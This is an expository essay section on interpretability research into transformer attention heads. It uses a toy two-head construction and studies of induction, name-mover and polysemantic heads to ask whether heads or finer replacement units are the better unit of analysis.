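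Two heads can do this, up to a factor. Let $B$ send $p$ to $c$, $q$ to $d$, and the other two token vectors to zero. Head 1 has a zero QK matrix and the OV matrix $B$. Head 2 has the OV matrix $-B$ and a QK matrix that gives S a score of $\ln9$ from either P or Q and gives every other pair a score of zero.

| Sequence | Head 1's weight on the last token | Head 2's weight on the last token | Head 1 adds | Head 2 adds | Output |
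|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N P | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.5c$ | $-0.5c$ | 0 |
| S P | 0.5 | 0.1 | $0.5c$ | $-0.1c$ | $0.4c$ |
| N Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.5d$ | $-0.5d$ | 0 |
| S Q | 0.5 | 0.1 | $0.5d$ | $-0.1d$ | $0.4d$ |

Multiplying both OV matrices by 2.5 would bring the outputs up to $c$ and $d$. Without S, both heads take plain averages and their outputs cancel exactly, however long the sequence is.

On its own, head 1 writes $c$ at P whether or not S is present, and head 2 writes against $c$. The rule "S, then P" appears in neither description. Yet the two heads have different QK matrices and nonzero OV matrices, so they are the canonical heads of every layer that computes this function. This uniqueness means that no exact rewriting of the layer as a sum of heads can put the rule in a single head.

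This toy layer simplifies an algorithm from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. As in the skip-trigrams above, the right output depended on both the attending token and the token it attends to. The trained models encoded each skip-trigram in at least two heads. The researchers called this attention head superposition, by analogy with networks that represent more features than they have neurons, and warned against studying one head in isolation.

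Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, they reported that two heads are enough to implement many such skip-trigrams with zero loss. One head always predicts the continuation, and the other cancels that prediction unless the starting token is present. In trained models the division is less clean, because each head handles some of the skip-trigrams. The researchers were no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word. According to a blunter criticism published with *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, the heads may have been carrying out an exact algorithm that nobody had yet understood.

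A job that needs two heads is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for superposition in the strict sense of more jobs than heads. A later toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) does fit the strict sense. It compresses five sparse "true" heads into two, and the five form a regular geometric pattern. But the model takes the five attention patterns as input and mixes them linearly. A real head can't do this because, by the independence theorem, no head's attention pattern equals the average of two different heads' patterns on all inputs.

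### Heads with recognisable jobs

The best-known example of a head with a clear function is the induction head. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head attends from the second "Harry" to "Potter" and raises the probability of "Potter". Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The induction head needs a head in an earlier layer to record at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry".

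A task can depend on several heads with distinguishable functions. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces this to a circuit in which duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and S-inhibition heads use this to reduce attention to "John". Name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output, while negative name mover heads make that name less likely.

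The circuit also includes backup name movers, which normally don't copy the name but start to if someone disables the regular ones. Removing a head, the usual test of its importance, may therefore have little effect even when the head matters, because another head can take over. Kamath and colleagues found the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where changing an induction prediction required intervening on roughly 3–10% of heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect.

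Pruning studies remove heads on a larger scale, and a well-known 2019 paper concludes in its title that "Specialized heads do the heavy lifting, the rest can be pruned." *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) masks heads one after another and classifies them as English-specific, Hindi-specific, language-agnostic or miscellaneous. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that masking the 50 most influential "retrieval heads" lowers performance on some reasoning tasks by up to 50%.

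None of this conflicts with the theorem. Removing a canonical head always changes the layer's output on some input, but that input may not be in the test set, or the change may not matter to the task. A large drop in performance also doesn't prove that a head has only one function, because removing the head removes all its functions.

*HydraHead* (2026) gives evidence that heads are at least a better unit than layers. It compares the outputs of all 448 heads in the language model Qwen3-1.7B and finds a nearly orthogonal pair in most layers. This is weak evidence, since random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal too. The causal result is more informative, as it shows that some layers contain both heads that long-context performance depends on and heads that the model can do without. A description of the whole layer would miss this difference.

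### Heads with several jobs

Most of these findings come from studying heads on a chosen task. When researchers look at the same heads on ordinary text, they often find that the heads do other things as well.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They trained it on the heads' outputs $Z_1,\dots,Z_h$, placed side by side before the output projection. On average, 3 to 21 features were active per token, and the reconstructions preserved 76–99% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions. Human judges could interpret about 80% of a sample of 30 features per layer.

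Each feature is a vector with one slice per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. For each head, Kissane and colleagues examine the ten features that have the largest share of their length in that head's slice. They estimate that at least 90% of heads are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles.

I think the 90% is only a rough figure. The slices come from before the output projection, so the shares depend partly on the coordinates inside each head. The figure also depends on what counts as one role. The study found hundreds of induction features, each for a single token, such as "'board' is next by induction". Whether an induction head has one role or hundreds depends on whether these features are grouped.

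*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had found that this head helps compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text, it also links the pieces of long words that the tokeniser splits, and attends from the last three digits of a year to the first. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. Even so, knowing the behaviours was not enough to predict the head in detail, because nobody expected the year behaviour to be strong only for years from 1000 to 1986.

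Luger and colleagues point out that a head can have several jobs without superposition. An ordinary neuron writes along one direction, so a later layer needs other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head with an OV matrix of rank 64 can write each job's result in a different direction, and later layers can read the results separately.

By contrast, another head in their study had seemed to select the correct answer on multiple-choice questions, but hardly any of its strongest examples on general text were questions of that kind. It appears to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant to what comes next. Luger and colleagues guess that this is a single job that was described too narrowly at first, though they can't yet state it precisely enough to test.

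A third head shows why it can be hard to tell what a head does from the tokens it attends to. In 98% of 185 test sentences, each listing four cities from one country and one from elsewhere, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. In ordinary text, it also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly unrelated "a". The text was about Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia-related features at that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. So the head was still attending from a country's name to something associated with a different country, but only someone who knew what the earlier head had written could see this.

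A head's label can also change when better controls are used. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) reclassifies one of the heads it studies as a prefix-attention head and finds that it isn't a strong duplicate-token head either. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) confirms that many heads in translation models have specific functions, but also finds heads that serve several relations across languages and grammatical phenomena.

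### How much evidence there is for jobs spread over heads

Researchers have looked for functions spread across several heads by training replacement units and checking which heads those units draw on. The four main designs differ in how much of the original attention they keep.

| Method | Small unit | Where its attention pattern comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on outputs | A direction in the heads' combined output | The original heads |
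| Multi-token transcoder | One feature read, moved and written | A learned combination of the original heads' patterns |
| Low-rank sparse attention | A head that writes one direction | Newly learned queries and keys |
| Parameter decomposition | A rank-one part of a weight matrix | The original heads, with some parts switched off |

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. In a restricted version, each feature had to use the attention pattern of a single head. This version needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features were harder to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues call this a moderate update in favour of superposition. Some of the gap was expected, because a feature that can combine patterns freely has more ways to fit the data.

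They also found signs that attention features cross layers. An autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. If that is typical, using the whole layer instead of the head as the unit of analysis wouldn't solve the problem.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, went further and learned new attention patterns. They trained a replacement for each attention layer, called Lorsa, to reproduce the layer's output on text. Lorsa has about 6,000 small heads for each 12-head layer of Pythia-160M and about 32,000 for each 32-head layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with only 64 or 128 active at a time. It uses about eight times as many weights as the original layer. In 24 automated comparisons with sparse autoencoders, Lorsa's units scored as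 easier to interpret in six, harder in three and about the same in the rest.

Some of these units respond to very specific properties of the input. Given "36+62=", three units in Llama respond to the first number. One responds if the number is between 27 and 43, one if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and one if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

He and colleagues estimate that about 25% of their units spread over several original heads. One such unit predicts "you" by induction and draws almost equally on two heads in the same layer, but each of those heads also does induction by itself. This looks more like one task split between two heads than like the toy layer with S and P, where neither head contains the rule.

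The strongest case so far comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer, then split its weight matrices into rank-one parts. The method looks for parts that it can switch off in any combination on a given text without changing the model's predictions. Of nearly 10,000 parts in use, about 205 matter for a typical token.

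In the second layer, one query part and one key part are active on more than 96% of tokens. Together they raise attention to recent tokens in several heads, including the one that researchers would normally label the previous-token head. Switching off the query part greatly reduced that attention in every head where it had been strong. This is causal evidence, unlike the observation that most parts have nonzero weights in several heads. (Bushnaq and colleagues regard the weights alone as weak evidence.)

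Whether attending to recent tokens is one job or several depends partly on definition. The heads that do it read largely different information from those tokens. If their QK matrices were exactly equal, they would merge into one canonical head with a larger OV matrix, and attending to recent tokens would be a single head's job. But each head also attends for other reasons, so their QK matrices differ and they stay separate. Other parts are concentrated in far fewer heads. For example, a query part that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and attends back to "it" or "there" is mainly in one head, and to a lesser extent in a second.

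Luger and colleagues, writing in the same spring, suspect that some attention features spread over several heads but say there is no confirmed example in a real language model. This is compatible with the other studies because their standard is stricter. The behaviour must be hard to understand in any one head and become clear only when several are viewed together. The shared induction unit doesn't meet this standard, and the previous-token parts probably don't either, since the main previous-token head is recognisable alone. There is good evidence that heads share work in trained models, but it is much less certain that someone studying them one at a time would miss whole behaviours.

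### Why smaller units do not contradict the theorem

Thousands of smaller heads can replace a layer's heads even if the original heads are unique, partly because the two kinds are counted differently. Lorsa's units share queries and keys in groups, with 64 units per group in Pythia-160M. Without the rule that only some units are active, each group would merge into one canonical head, so the 6,144 units would amount to 96 heads.

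The activity rule keeps the units distinct, but it also prevents an exact match. Say a bare layer has 12 heads of size 64 and full rank, and its replacement has 64 active units. In a small enough region of three-token inputs, the same 64 units stay active for the last token, so the replacement's output for that token is an ordinary sum of heads. If this sum matched the original layer everywhere in the region, the two would have the same canonical heads. But the original OV matrices have a total rank of $12\times64=768$, whereas 64 units that each write one direction have a total rank of at most 64.

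A replacement can still approximate the original layer well on text. The theorem compares layers on every possible sequence of vectors, and almost none of these would ever come from text. He et al. sampled their training data from 800 million tokens and minimised the average error on that sample. A replacement that works on English prose may therefore fail on code or on deliberately unusual inputs.

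Parameter decomposition depends on data in another way. Its parts and a small remainder add up exactly to the original weights, so the layer has its original heads when everything is switched on. Switching parts off makes it an approximation. Bushnaq and colleagues report a prediction loss of 2.71 for their original model. Without the remainder, the loss is 2.72 with all parts on, 2.84 when they randomly weaken the parts judged unimportant for each token, and 2.94 when they remove those parts, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. When an optimiser searched for the most damaging way to weaken those parts, 20 steps did moderate harm and 160 steps destroyed the predictions.

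The theorem also limits a test that Luger and colleagues propose for the head with three jobs, which is to find three heads that each do one job and together reproduce the original. The three can reproduce it on all inputs only if they share the original QK matrix, or if any heads with other QK matrices cancel among themselves. Heads that share a QK matrix attend in the same places, so each would still attend for all three jobs, and only their OV matrices could distinguish them. A split into heads that each attend for a different job has to be approximate, and researchers would have to judge it on data.

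### The case for keeping heads

Heads don't depend on an analyst's choices, an advantage that none of their replacements fully shares. The features an autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary, the penalty on active units and the training text. In the comparisons by Bushnaq and colleagues, transcoders for the feed-forward layers used roughly as many features as they were given. Parameter decomposition did better, settling at 6,500 to 7,000 parts across an eightfold range of capacities, but it still depends on a loss function with five terms. Removing a head doesn't require fitting a separate model of the network, and it introduces no reconstruction error.

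The head is also where tokens compete for attention. Raising one token's score lowers the weight of all the others in that head but has no direct effect on the layer's other heads. Luger and colleagues suggest that a head could use this to follow a rule like "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. Splitting the score into feature pairs would show why A and B each attract attention, but the rule would appear only in the competition between them. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from rank-one query-key features but couldn't match the originals well with a reasonable number of features.

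Some computations may need a whole head. Induction has to copy many different tokens, so methods whose units each write only one direction split it into hundreds of pieces. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reports results from an earlier parameter decomposition method on a toy transformer trained only to do induction. The method found only one part in each of five of the six query, key and value matrices, so the rule for where to attend was simple. It needed 11 parts for the value matrix that carries the copied content.

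The finer units also confirm much of what researchers had concluded from heads. Lorsa's units include versions of induction heads, name movers, successor heads (which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday") and heads that suppress repetition. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) re-examined the circuit that predicts "Mary" by splitting its heads into components. The components that detect the repeated "John" contribute most to a duplicate-token head's attention, and disabling them largely suppresses that attention. The S-inhibition and name mover heads also behaved as originally described.

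The same decomposition contained no component specific to "Mary", which the paper lists as a limitation. But there may have been none to find. A name mover head has to copy whichever name remains, and a general copying operation could copy "Mary" without a component specific to that name.
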